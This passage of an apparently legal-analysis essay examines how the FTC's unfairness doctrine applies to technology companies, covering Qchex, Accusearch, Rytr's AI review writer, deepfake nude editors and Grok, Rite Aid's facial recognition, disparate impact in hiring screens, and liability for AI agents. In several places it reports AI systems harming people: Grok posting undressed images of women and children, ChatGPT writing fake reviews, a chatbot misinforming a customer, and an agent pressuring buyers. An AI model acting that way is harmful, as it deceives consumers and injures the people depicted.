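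McKeown said she was not holding Qchex liable for aiding the fraudsters, and she took no position on whether Section 5 allows such liability. She held Qchex liable for its own practice of creating and delivering checks it had not verified. This limits the ruling, because Qchex, unlike a company that sells blank check paper, turned stolen account numbers into checks that looked genuine.

It was no defense that the thieves could have hurt the same people some other way. In any case, some victims' account details were never stolen. One woman received a $4,000 Qchex check from a man she had met online, who suggested she keep $1,000 and wire the rest to a friend in Nigeria. The check was bad, and she owed the bank the money.

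The case is also the best guide to cases where nobody can quantify the benefits. The FTC submitted a declaration from a law professor who studied payment systems, explaining that the large banks offered the same service more cheaply and securely and that companies like PayPal did something similar. Emailed checks were more unusual, but recipients needed special ink and paper to print them, and many businesses would not accept them. Qchex replied with a short declaration from one of its executives. The trial judge called it "uncorroborated and self-serving" and, on this evidence, ruled for the FTC without a trial.

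The FTC can meet its burden with a good qualitative comparison, at least if the company offers no evidence of its own. If the FTC has no evidence either, it should lose, because it has to prove that the benefits do not outweigh the injury. Public policy can partly make up for what is missing, but only as supporting evidence.

Qchex could probably have prevented much of the fraud. In 2005 it began depositing between three and twenty cents in a user's bank account and asking the user to report the amount. This test was sensible, but it did not apply to emailed checks, and a user who had verified one account could draw checks on others. The court's order let the owners go on creating checks if they verified accounts properly, so honest users would have lost very little.

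Later in 2010 the Ninth Circuit (2010) relied on Neovi in a short ruling against InterBill, a payment processor that had debited consumers' bank accounts without their authorization. The judges repeated that a practice can be unfair even if the company doesn't know it harms consumers. The case was easy, however, because the trial court had found that InterBill either knew the debits were unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out. No appeals court has applied the rule to a company whose customers mostly used its product honestly.

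### Accusearch and the bank robber's highway

Accusearch sold records of people's phone calls through its website, Abika.com. It passed each order to an outside researcher, then emailed the results to the customer. With few exceptions, phone companies cannot legally disclose these records without the subscriber's consent, so the researchers almost inevitably got them by fraud or theft.

Accusearch argued that it had broken no law, since the statute that protects phone records binds only phone companies. Judge Harris Hartz (2009), writing for the Tenth Circuit in *FTC v. Accusearch Inc*, rejected this argument because a practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. He said little about benefits. The trial judge had found none, according to the FTC's *District Court Bars Sale of Consumers' Telephone Records to Third Parties* (2008), and Accusearch did not contest any of the three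 parts of the unfairness test on appeal.

The more useful passage concerns Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide. Hartz held that a service loses this protection if it "specifically encourages" what is unlawful about the content. He wrote that the builder of a highway is not responsible for a bank robber who escapes on it, but that Accusearch had sought orders for confidential records and paid people to find those records.

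Hartz's distinction helps to place Qchex, although he was not defining unfairness. Accusearch's business in phone records could not exist without wrongdoing. Qchex did not ask anyone to commit fraud, and a user could write an honest check on the site, yet more than half the money came from accounts it later froze. A general-purpose AI model is much closer to Hartz's highway, unless its maker knows that the people using it for one particular purpose are mostly wrongdoers.

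### Rytr's review writer

Rytr sold an AI writing tool with 43 "use cases", such as emails, blog posts and product descriptions, for up to $29 a month. From April 2021, one use case generated testimonials and reviews. The FTC's 2024 complaint, *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, describes a session in which a user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The tool produced a review in the voice of a thrilled dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat.

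Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and 630 had generated more than 100. One subscriber produced over 39,200 in December 2022 alone, for "replica" designer handbags and watches, and another produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services. A subscriber who signed up with a business email address generated thousands of reviews of a business with the same name.

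The FTC charged Rytr with unfairness and with giving its users the means to deceive. Rytr settled, and the consent order banned it from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials (*Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment*, Federal Register, 2024). Commissioners Holyoak and Ferguson dissented.

### The unfairness charge

The FTC's majority made four claims:

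1. The tool invented details, so nearly every review it wrote would be false for the person who posted it.
2. Subscribers were likely to post the reviews.
3. Readers could not tell them from real reviews and would waste money on worse products.
4. The tool had no legitimate use, or almost none, to set against this harm.

Nobody disputed that fake reviews mislead shoppers. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected mainly that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of the draft reviews. She also noted that the FTC had not identified a draft that was untrue; the shampoo, for example, may have reduced shedding.

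Consumer Reports (2024), which urged the FTC to approve the settlement, replied that the statute covers harm that is merely likely. A customer review is supposed to report the customer's own experience, and Rytr made up the experience. Truth in Advertising (2024), another consumer group, stressed that users did not have to enter anything about their experience with a product.

Consumer Reports is right that the FTC did not have to wait for a victim, but the missing evidence still matters. The review writer had been available for years and online reviews are public, so if subscribers had posted tens of thousands of Rytr's drafts, investigators should have been able to find a few by searching for the text. But it is hard to imagine a use for 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches other than posting them.

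Holyoak's other main objection was about benefits. A drafting aid saves time, and it may lead people to write honest reviews they would otherwise have skipped, which helps other shoppers. Even a wrong draft can be useful, because an owner who reads that a shampoo reduces shedding might remember that her own dog had started to shed more, and say so. Rytr also offered up to three versions at a time, which suggested to Holyoak that it expected users to compare drafts rather than post them blindly.

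According to Consumer Reports, a user who wanted an honest review would have had to delete most of the invented details and add her own, so the draft saved her little work. Rytr had advertised reviews in "four easy steps", which did not include editing. Consumer Reports also cited Truth in Advertising's finding that Rytr marketed the service to businesses, which are less likely than ordinary shoppers to need help writing honest reviews of products they have used.

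Both sides treat Rytr's subscribers as though they were all alike. The benefits Holyoak describes are real for someone writing one review, or even ten, but not credible for a subscriber who generates more than 1,200 a day, since nobody has that many products to review or the time to correct the drafts. The majority made the opposite mistake when it said that the tool had almost no legitimate use, because it offered no figures on subscribers who wrote only a few reviews.

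The FTC would have had a stronger case if it had challenged the lack of a limit on reviews. Consumer Reports argued that Rytr should have capped the number of reviews per user, at least for the same product, and watched for abuse. A cap of twenty a month would have preserved nearly every benefit that Holyoak described. She also defended unlimited plans because people like to write without worrying about a word count, but Rytr could have kept the other 42 uses unlimited. An order requiring a cap would also have addressed her complaint that the outright ban went too far. Like the order against Qchex, it would have removed the dangerous practice and left the product available.

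### Ferguson's knowledge rule

The deception charge rested on a theory called means and instrumentalities, under which a supplier is liable for giving others the means to deceive consumers. It goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing manufacturer that put false wool labels on its goods. The shops that bought the goods knew the labels were false, but their customers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible. The FTC later applied the theory to makers of punchboards, which shops used to run illegal lotteries.

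Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, noted that Rytr had not itself deceived anyone and that its tool, unlike a false label or a punchboard, had lawful uses. Pencils, printers and word processors also have lawful uses, and people can write fake reviews with them too. He argued that Section 5 cannot forbid every product that people might use to deceive. He compared this to copyright law, under which the Supreme Court allowed the sale of video recorders in 1984 because they had many lawful uses.

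From this he drew the rule that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it "knows, or has reason to know" that the person receiving it will use it to violate Section 5. His main example was Waltham, a clockmaker that licensed its famous name to another firm, knew the firm was using it to mislead buyers, and did nothing. He added that the FTC had recently dropped a similar provision from a rule on impersonation, after companies objected that it would make them liable for customers they knew nothing about. The agency then proposed a new version with a knowledge requirement.

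Ferguson concluded that the FTC had no case because it had not alleged that Rytr knew of any deceptive review. He also objected that generative AI was too new for aggressive enforcement, and that punishing a company for a tool that helps people write raises a First Amendment problem.

Ferguson conceded that he might have supported the case if the tool really had almost no legitimate use. He therefore disagreed with the majority partly over facts that neither side had investigated.

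His rule is reasonable, but he is not consistent about it. Near the end he writes that the government must show that the defendant "knew" it was taking part in someone else's violation, which is much stricter than "reason to know". The difference could have decided this case. Rytr's own records showed that one business had generated thousands of reviews, apparently of itself. A company that reads such records has reason to know what the reviews are for, but it is unclear whether anyone at Rytr read them.

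Consumer Reports argued for an even lower threshold for liability, quoting a 1999 FTC statement that a supplier is liable if it has reason to expect that consumers "may possibly be deceived". But the FTC was writing about companies that pass on their own misleading claims. If that standard applied to tools, it would cover word processors, and Ferguson's concern would be justified.

### The reversal

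On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside the Rytr order, after the White House told it in the AI Action Plan to review old orders that might burden AI. The agency's only two remaining commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both voted in favor, and Rytr consented. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* notes that in 25 years the FTC had reopened orders on its own initiative only a few times, nearly always to modify them.

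In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners largely adopted the two dissents. They found that the complaint had shown neither that injury was likely nor that Rytr knew or had reason to know of any violation. They also faulted their predecessors for dismissing the tool's benefits without "empirical or even qualitative evidence", which implies that qualitative evidence could be enough.

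Parts of their reasoning are weak. They wrote that the original complaint acknowledged an honest use, the editable first draft, but the paragraph they cited describes only how quickly the tool produced realistic reviews. They also counted in Rytr's favor that consumers benefit from new tools in general. That argument is even broader than weighing the benefits of the whole product, and it would help any defendant with a new invention. They did not mention Neovi, the closest appeals court ruling on whether a company can be liable for unfairness when its users commit the fraud, although Consumer Reports had raised it.

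The decision angered consumer groups. In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025), Ben Winters called it "a green light for scammers". That goes too far, since an FTC rule still forbids businesses to post fake reviews. Hogan Lovells reports that the agency sent warning letters to ten companies under that rule the same day as the decision. But stopping one supplier is much easier than tracking down every business that posts its output.

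No judge considered the case, so neither the settlement nor its reversal binds a court. A future FTC could bring the same charge against a similar company, preferably with evidence that reviews had been posted.

A case against a general-purpose chatbot would be harder. ChatGPT wrote ten fake five-star reviews of a restaurant in Washington when Consumer Reports asked for them. But Consumer Reports accepted that the balance of harms and benefits is different for a product with countless uses, because anticipating every abuse takes more effort and a clumsy restriction can block something valuable. It still thought OpenAI should take at least some measures against obvious requests for fake reviews. That seems right, since a request that contains the word "fake" is among the easiest kinds of abuse to detect.

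### Sexual images of real people

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose image editor. Complaints and its own logs show that some users upload photographs of classmates, colleagues or former partners and use the software to make these people appear nude.

On the day of the launch, the company knows only that somebody will probably try this. Under Ferguson's rule it is not liable, because it has no reason to suspect any particular customer. Once a complaint identifies an account, the company has reason to know what that customer is doing and should stop serving him. The difficult stage is in between, when the company knows from its logs that one request in a hundred is of this kind, but not who will make the next one. A company can avoid liability by not looking too closely if "reason to know" requires suspicion of a particular person. But if a known rate of abuse is enough, the rule comes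 close to McKeown's question about predictable consequences.

A more basic problem is that Ferguson's rule applies only when the user violates Section 5, which covers acts "in or affecting commerce". A business that posts fake reviews of itself clearly meets that requirement, but a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate probably does not. In the teenager's case, the means and instrumentalities theory could fail no matter how much the company knows.

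The FTC would do better to charge the company with unfairness for its own conduct, as it did with Qchex. McKeown held that Qchex's liability did not depend on its users' liability. The company here would also do more than supply a tool, because its software makes the image. For the same reason, Section 230 would probably not protect it, although courts have not settled how that law applies to generative AI.

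The company's best defense would be to dispute the injury. A fake nude reveals no private fact, and distress alone does not ordinarily count. But victims can also lose jobs, change schools, pay to have images removed or face extortion. The FTC has treated the publication of real intimate images as unfair, including in a 2018 case that shut down a "revenge porn" site called MyEx. Congress has since put realistic fakes under the same criminal ban as real images. The FTC could cite that ban as evidence, though not as its main ground. It would be easier to show that victims could not reasonably avoid the injury. They never used the product, and they could protect themselves only by keeping every photograph of their faces away from other people.

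To weigh the benefits, a court would compare the editor with and without a filter. Suppose users make 50 million edits a month, and 500,000 of them are sexual images of real people who have not consented. A filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else, such as swimwear advertisements and medical pictures. It would prevent 475,000 of the images and block 495,000 harmless requests. The filter would do more good than harm, and showing this doesn't require dollar values, because the two numbers are nearly equal and one fake nude does far more harm than one failed edit. If only 500 of the 50 million edits were abusive, the same filter would block about a thousand harmless requests for each image it stopped, and the company could reasonably look for a more precise one.

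The company has fewer options if it has released the model for anyone to download. It cannot add a filter to copies on other people's computers, so the FTC would have to show that the abuse was predictable at release. That is easier to show now than a few years ago.

Enforcers have had the least trouble with products made for harmful uses. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of sixteen websites that undress people in photographs, relying partly on California's law against unfair business practices. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. One operator, Briver, settled in 2025 for $100,000 and agreed to stop. Like the punchboards, these sites have hardly any honest use, so enforcers don't need to ask what their owners knew.

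Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was a test case involving a more general tool. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had it undress women and some children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Consumer groups had asked the FTC and state officials in August 2025 to investigate Grok's image generator over its "spicy" setting, so the company had some warning. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on January 14 and two days later demanded that xAI stop. British and European regulators also opened investigations that month.

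X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Requiring payment makes users easier to trace, which may deter some from misuse, but the company also earns money from those who continue. The later restriction matters more for the third part of the test because it suggests that a safeguard was available at a cost the company could accept.

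The FTC has a more specific power over the spread of such images. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, real or fake, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and the FTC can treat a failure to do so as an unfair or deceptive practice. The duty applies to platforms that host what users post, but not to an image editor that only returns the picture to the person who asked for it. The FTC would still have to prove all three parts of the unfairness test against that editor's company.

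## Algorithms that misjudge people

For almost eight years, the drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters in hundreds of its stores. The software often matched the wrong people, and staff followed them, searched them or told them to leave. The FTC filed a case against the company in December 2023, which Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* describes as the agency's first use of its authority against algorithmic bias. But the legal theory did not depend on bias, which matters more now that the FTC has renounced discrimination claims under Section 5.

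### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid used its facial recognition system from October 2012 to July 2020, according to NCJA's *Rite Aid Barred From Using Facial Recognition After Profiling Likely Shoplifters*. The FTC (2023) said in its complaint that Rite Aid and two vendors built a database of people the company suspected of theft or other wrongdoing. The database held at least tens of thousands of entries, partly because Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

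Software compared shoppers' faces on camera with the database and gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold, staff received an alert on their phones with both pictures and an instruction, but usually without the score. For most entries, the instruction was to ask the person to leave and to call the police if they refused.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did very little to check whether the matches were right. The company did not test the software before using it or ask either vendor for test results, even though the first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid had standards for the pictures in its database, but staff regularly added blurry or badly lit ones. The training materials barely mentioned false matches, if at all.

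Rite Aid did not track false matches either. Its later software let staff mark an alert as a bad match, but staff recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. They still logged thousands of false matches. The FTC had no reliable error rate, so it also looked for alerts that made no geographical sense. In one five-day period, a single picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores from coast to coast. A picture that a store in the Bronx added in May 2020 set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles.

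Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match, and she was so distraught that her mother missed work. Employees at another store called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

Rite Aid's use of facial recognition burdened some areas more than others. About 80% of all its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. The alerts also seem to have been less reliable where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Alerts in those areas were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong.

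In its press release, the FTC went further and said the software was more likely to produce false matches in those neighborhoods. That inference is reasonable, but the complaint gives no false-match rate for any neighborhood or race.

Rite Aid settled while in bankruptcy. It accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security or surveillance and agreed to delete the pictures and any models built from them. It said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition, according to ABC7's *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores*. No judge ruled on whether the practice was unfair. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, before the ban expired.

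### Why the shoppers could not avoid it

Some of the injuries the FTC listed, such as distress and damage to reputation, are weak by its own standards. But staff also searched people, called the police on them and sent them away without medicines they had come to buy. In the Kochava case, Judge Winmill defined injury as the invasion of a legally protected interest. That easily covers a search or a detention, since tort law has protected people from both for centuries. The humiliation can then strengthen the case under the 1980 exception for emotional harm.

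A false match injures a shopper only when somebody acts on it. If an employee compares the two pictures and ignores the alert, the shopper is in much the same position as the people whose false terrorist flags TransUnion never sent to anyone. The injury therefore depends on how often the software is wrong and on what staff do next. Rite Aid did badly on both. When the instructions in an alert were only to observe a shopper or offer customer service, employees more often recorded asking the person to leave than simply observing.

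Shoppers had no reason to expect any of this because Rite Aid did not tell them what the cameras were for and instructed employees not to reveal it. A sign on the door would have helped some people stay away, but not someone who needed to pick up a prescription. Even a shopper who knew about the system had no way to find out that her face resembled a stranger's in a blurry photograph. She could shop elsewhere after a false accusation, but she would already have been harmed.

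In the complaint, the FTC asserts without explanation that benefits did not outweigh these harms. Catching shoplifters benefits customers if smaller losses lead to lower prices. But the FTC challenged the use of the system "without taking reasonable steps" against false matches, so the relevant cost is that of those steps. The Bronx picture alone accounted for nearly 5% of all the system's alerts while it was in use that spring and summer, and deleting it would have cost almost nothing. Because false matches don't catch thieves, many of the precautions that protected shoppers would also have made the system more effective.

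The FTC did not mention race in its unfairness count. It would have had much the same case if the errors had affected everyone equally. The racial pattern was mainly evidence that Rite Aid had ignored a foreseeable risk. Under a separate legal theory, the unequal pattern is itself unlawful.

### Discrimination as an unfair practice

Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule hurts one group more than another without a good enough reason. In October 2022 the FTC charged Passport Automotive, a car dealership group, with discrimination as an unfair practice. JD Supra's *Update on Discrimination and Unfairness* reported that the FTC's majority called this a "straightforward application" of Section 5.

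Selbst and Barocas (2023) give the fullest defense of the idea in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that civil rights statutes leave gaps because Congress wrote them for particular decisions, such as whether to hire, lend or rent. A phone's face recognition can work worse for some groups without any such decision being made. The statutes also bind only certain parties. Federal employment law covers employers, employment agencies and labor organizations, but not a company that sells them a hiring test, according to The Regulatory Review's *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024). Section 5 has neither limit, so the FTC could act against the vendor as well as its customers.

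The FTC also doesn't need an individual plaintiff. A person rejected by an algorithm often doesn't know that it made a mistake, or that it made the same mistake about thousands of others. The agency can demand a company's records before it sues, and it doesn't have to assemble a class of plaintiffs.

The unfairness test doesn't require proof of intent, but this is only a small advantage because a disparate-impact claim doesn't require it either. An employer can, however, defend a rule with unequal effects as a business necessity. In an earlier article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst warned that this defense might protect most data mining, since the software is designed to find whatever predicts success at work. An applicant can still win by showing that a less harmful alternative would serve the employer as well, but she has to identify that alternative without having seen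 the system.

Upturn (2022), a research and advocacy group, pointed out that civil rights laws do not require companies to take comprehensive steps to measure discrimination by their algorithms. The FTC's case against Rite Aid partly filled this gap by treating the failure to test for errors as part of the unfair practice.

Selbst and Barocas are less convincing about injury. They would count harm to the "social standing" of a whole group as substantial, but such harm is highly subjective and nearly impossible to weigh against benefits. Their example of a phone that keeps failing to recognize its owner doesn't depend on that kind of harm. The phone is worth less to her, which Ohlhausen would count as financial injury.

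### The objections and the Texas ruling

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips* argues against the Passport charge from the text of the law. When Congress wants to ban discrimination, Phillips argued, it uses that word and names the groups it is protecting, but Section 5 names no groups. He thought the FTC's reading could make it illegal for a company's results to differ by customers' qualifications or loyalty.

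*Dissenting and Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) concerns the FTC's case against Coulter, an Arizona car dealer. The FTC alleged that Coulter charged Latino customers higher interest markups and more for add-ons than non-Latino white customers. Holyoak supported a claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, but opposed a second claim of "unfair discrimination" based on the same facts. The second claim brought no additional relief, and she thought its real purpose was to establish a power the FTC could use where the credit law does not apply. She wrote that it was "no coincidence" that the FTC had asserted this power only in consent orders, "outside the scrutiny of courts".

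She was right about the record, but it proves little about the law. The FTC's data security cases had almost all ended in settlements too, until Wyndham contested one and lost its appeal. Section 5 mentions neither hacking nor discrimination.

Phillips's point about protected groups is harder to answer. If an algorithm's mistakes cause substantial injury, the FTC can challenge them regardless of which group suffers most. The group matters only if the mistakes would otherwise be lawful and the FTC wants to treat them as unlawful because of the disparity. The FTC would then have to decide which disparities count, and section 45(n) doesn't list any protected groups.

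Judge J. Campbell Barker, a federal judge in Texas, ruled against a very similar theory in September 2023. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates financial companies, has its own power over unfair practices, under a definition that Congress copied almost word for word from the FTC's. In March 2022 the CFPB told its examiners to treat discrimination as unfair. Barker vacated that instruction and barred the CFPB from applying the theory to members of the trade associations that had sued, as Manatt's *CFPB Loses Major UDAAP Case* explains.

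Barker wanted clear authorization from Congress for a power of such economic and political significance, and he didn't find it. The CFPB's statute covers unfairness and discrimination in separate sections, and its unfairness section mentions neither protected classes nor disparate impact. He also quoted Selbst and Barocas's remark that people typically think of discrimination as a separate problem from consumer protection. Selbst and Barocas go on to argue in the same sentence that the two problems merge when an industry sells products that discriminate.

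The ruling is a serious obstacle to an FTC claim, but it does not bind other courts. Part of it depends on how the CFPB's statute is organized, and the FTC Act is organized differently. Holyoak replies that Congress also gave the FTC a separate job of enforcing the credit law, which suggests Congress would have said so if it wanted the agency to police discrimination everywhere. The Supreme Court rejected Barker's other ground, that the CFPB's funding was unconstitutional, in 2024.

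### Federal policy in 2026

The FTC has adopted the dissenters' position. In a policy statement of August 7, 2026, it declared that Section 5 "contains no antidiscrimination cause of action, let alone a disparate-impact one". It will no longer bring disparate-impact claims under any law, although it will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending. Ferguson and Meador both voted for the change. The agency also modified obligations in earlier settlements with Passport, Napleton (another dealer), and one person formerly associated with Coulter, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Rejects Disparate-Impact Claims Under Consumer Law*.

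The FTC argues that disparate impact has no natural limit, because "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently". This argument works well against treating a disparity as an injury in itself, but it is weaker against a claim that satisfies all three parts of the unfairness test. The test would exclude most differences between groups, because they involve either no substantial injury or one that people could easily avoid.

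The statement follows an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules. Several other agencies, including the CFPB, have done so. For hiring, a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 matters more. According to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), the opinion presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job. It would leave employers liable only for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring tests (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

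The statutes remain in force. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* notes that disparate impact remains in Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, and that only Congress can remove it. Workers can still sue employers under that law. A future FTC could withdraw the 2026 statement, but it would then have to convince a judge who owes no deference to either version of the agency's view.

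The statement doesn't obviously rule out another case like Rite Aid's. That case was about careless errors that injured shoppers, and Rite Aid is not among the companies whose settlements the FTC modified in August.

### A hiring screen that is wrong one time in twenty

A hypothetical vendor's AI screens job applications for many employers. Of 100,000 qualified applicants a year, it wrongly rejects 5,000, or 5%. Its error rate is 4% for a larger group of applicants and 9% for a smaller one. Human reviewers used to wrongly reject 8% of both groups. Having people recheck every application that falls just short of the cutoff would cost the vendor $280,000 a year.

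| Wrongly rejected | Larger group (80,000) | Smaller group (20,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 6,400 (8%) | 1,600 (8%) | 8,000 |
| AI screen | 3,200 (4%) | 1,800 (9%) | 5,000 |
| AI screen with a second look | 1,600 (2%) | 600 (3%) | 2,200 |

The FTC would first have to show that applicants are "consumers", a word that section 45(n) does not define. Rite Aid's 2010 data security settlement with the FTC provides some support, because it defined "consumer", for the purpose of protecting personal information, to include "an individual seeking to become an employee". But that was a consent order, and its drafters may have mentioned job applicants explicitly because the word doesn't ordinarily cover them.

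The FTC's case is strongest against a job site that applicants sign up to use, because they are its customers even if they pay nothing. Its case is weaker against a vendor that applicants have never heard of, although Qchex's victims had not chosen to deal with Qchex either. It is weakest against an employer, because Congress has written separate laws about hiring. Holyoak gave a neutral human resources practice as an example of what "unfair discrimination" might cover next.

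If applicants do count, their injury depends on how many employers use the same screen. Someone who applies for forty jobs, each with a different screen that makes independent errors one time in twenty, will unfairly lose about two chances. If all forty employers use one screen with the same error rate, and it repeats its mistakes, one applicant in twenty will unfairly lose all forty chances and the rest will lose none. The total number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, but losing two chances is a nuisance, while being shut out of forty jobs could mean months without a wage, which is clearly a substantial injury.

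Applicants could hardly avoid the injury of being wrongly rejected by screening software. They don't choose the employer's software, and a standard rejection gives them no reason to suspect a mistake. Applying elsewhere doesn't help much if the other employers use the same screen. An appeal to a human reviewer might make the injury avoidable if applicants knew about it and it corrected the mistake before the job was filled.

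The vendor's strongest argument would be about benefits. Compared with human reviewers, its screen wrongly rejects 3,200 fewer people in the larger group and only 200 more in the smaller one. Section 45(n) covers benefits to consumers in general and does not require those benefits to go to the people who are injured. If rejected applicants are consumers, so are the applicants whom the screen treats more accurately, so a court should count their gains too, and that comparison favors the vendor.

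The vendor should lose if the FTC instead challenges the lack of a second look. A second look would prevent 2,800 wrong rejections at a cost of $100 each, and the vendor could keep everything that makes the screen better than human reviewers. If each wrongly rejected application had a one-in-twenty chance of leading to a job worth $10,000 more than the applicant's next best option, the expected loss from each wrong rejection was $500.

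The vendor would answer that someone still gets the job, and that this person gains roughly what the rejected applicant lost, so the net injury is much smaller than $500. This is a good objection to counting every wrong rejection as a full loss, but it is less persuasive when employers everywhere reject the same people. A year out of work harms one person more than slightly better odds of being hired help forty others. Employers also lose when they hire a weaker candidate, though that counts only if the loss harms consumers or competition.

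The outcome changes if closing the gap between the groups is expensive. If there were no second look, and retraining the screen would cost $5 million and prevent only 500 wrong rejections, the vendor could keep its 4% and 9% error rates without violating section 45(n). A rejected applicant could still bring a disparate-impact claim against the employer under Title VII, but perhaps not against the vendor.

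Lowering the cutoff for the smaller group would cost little, but a 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex. Free Press's *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* warns that an AI policy the FTC proposed in July 2026 could treat corrections for bias as deceptive. Reviewing every score just below the cutoff a second time should avoid both problems, because the vendor would apply the same rule to everyone.

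## Actions taken by AI agents

An AI agent can buy something, send a message or run code with little step-by-step direction from a person. An AI hiring screen, by contrast, produces a score, and somebody at the employer decides what to do with it. Section 5 forbids an unfair "act or practice", so if an agent does something harmful that nobody at the company chose or even knew about, the FTC first has to decide what the company's act or practice was.

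### Two descriptions of the same mistake

One answer is to treat whatever the agent does as the company's own act. Courts already treat salespeople roughly this way. A seller is liable under the FTC Act for a lie its salesman tells within his apparent authority, even if the seller tried to stop him. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit applied this rule to a company that used outside telemarketers.

Software seems like an easier case because it has no legal identity of its own. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a claim against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline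 to pay.

To win on this theory, the FTC would need records of what the agent did and evidence that the company was running it. It would not have to show that anyone was careless. But the third part of the unfairness test, which weighs the harm against any benefits, would then have almost no role. Buying the wrong ticket benefits nobody, so if the purchase itself is the practice, every sufficiently costly mistake is unfair, however hard the company worked to prevent it.

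That is close to strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm regardless of how careful it was. Kahn (2026) reports growing support for it in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, but warns that it might not work and could curtail open-source AI. Congress could choose strict liability for AI agents, but it is hard to read that choice into a statute that requires weighing benefits.

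The unfair practice could instead be the company's failure to test, contain or monitor the agent. The FTC framed its data security cases this way. In Wyndham, hackers stole the card numbers, but the FTC treated the hotel company's weak security as the unfair practice. For an agent, the FTC would have to identify the missing safeguard, show that going without it was likely to injure people, and show that the safeguard was worth its cost. Most of the evidence would be in the company's files, including error rates from its tests, reports of earlier incidents and warnings from staff.

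This second description suits most mistakes better because it allows that a careful company's agent can still get something wrong. The first works well when the agent did what the company set it up to do. For example, a company that tells an agent to sell as many warranties as possible can't plausibly call it an accident when the agent pressures customers until they pay.

Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that FTC chairman Ferguson objected to describing AI agents as if they were people at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. He saw this language as an attempt to shield companies from liability. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

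Ferguson is right that the tool cannot take the blame, but his example is an easy case because the tool does what its user directs. If a robot lawnmower gets out and destroys a neighbor's garden, nobody blames the mower, but it still matters whether the owner left the gate open or the manufacturer sold it with a faulty sensor. His remark rules out blaming the tool as an excuse, but it doesn't settle which of the two descriptions of what the company did wrong is correct.

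The remark can also be reconciled with his dissent in the Rytr case, where he wanted to protect the supplier of a tool from liability for what customers did with it if the supplier had no reason to suspect them. A company that runs its own agents in its own tests is both supplier and user, so his knowledge rule gives it little protection.

Ferguson added that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan reads this as creating a de facto federal standard that requires companies to keep detailed logs of who authorized each task and within what limits. A conference remark does not create a standard, but the advice is sensible because without such logs, neither side could prove much about what an agent did or why.

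### Charges without real consent

The closest precedents for harm to an agent's own user are the FTC's three cases about children's in-app purchases, against Apple, Google and Amazon. Google at first did not ask for a password. It later asked for one, but did not say what the charge was for or that entering the password would allow purchases for the next thirty minutes. Google settled in 2014 for at least $19 million in refunds.

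Only Amazon fought its case to a ruling. When it introduced in-app purchases in 2011, it didn't require a password for charges of any size. Within weeks, an employee described the problem internally as "near house on fire". The following year Amazon began requiring a password for single charges above $20, but children could still run up large bills through smaller charges.

In April 2016 Judge John Coughenour ruled for the FTC without a trial. He did not think parents could reasonably be expected to anticipate charges in an app that Amazon offered as free. When Amazon pointed out that it gave refunds readily, Coughenour replied that the time customers spent getting refunds was a further injury, and that some parents had never noticed the charges. He refused to order the lump sum of about $26.5 million that the FTC wanted and had Amazon invite customers to claim refunds instead. Both sides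 dropped their appeals in 2017.

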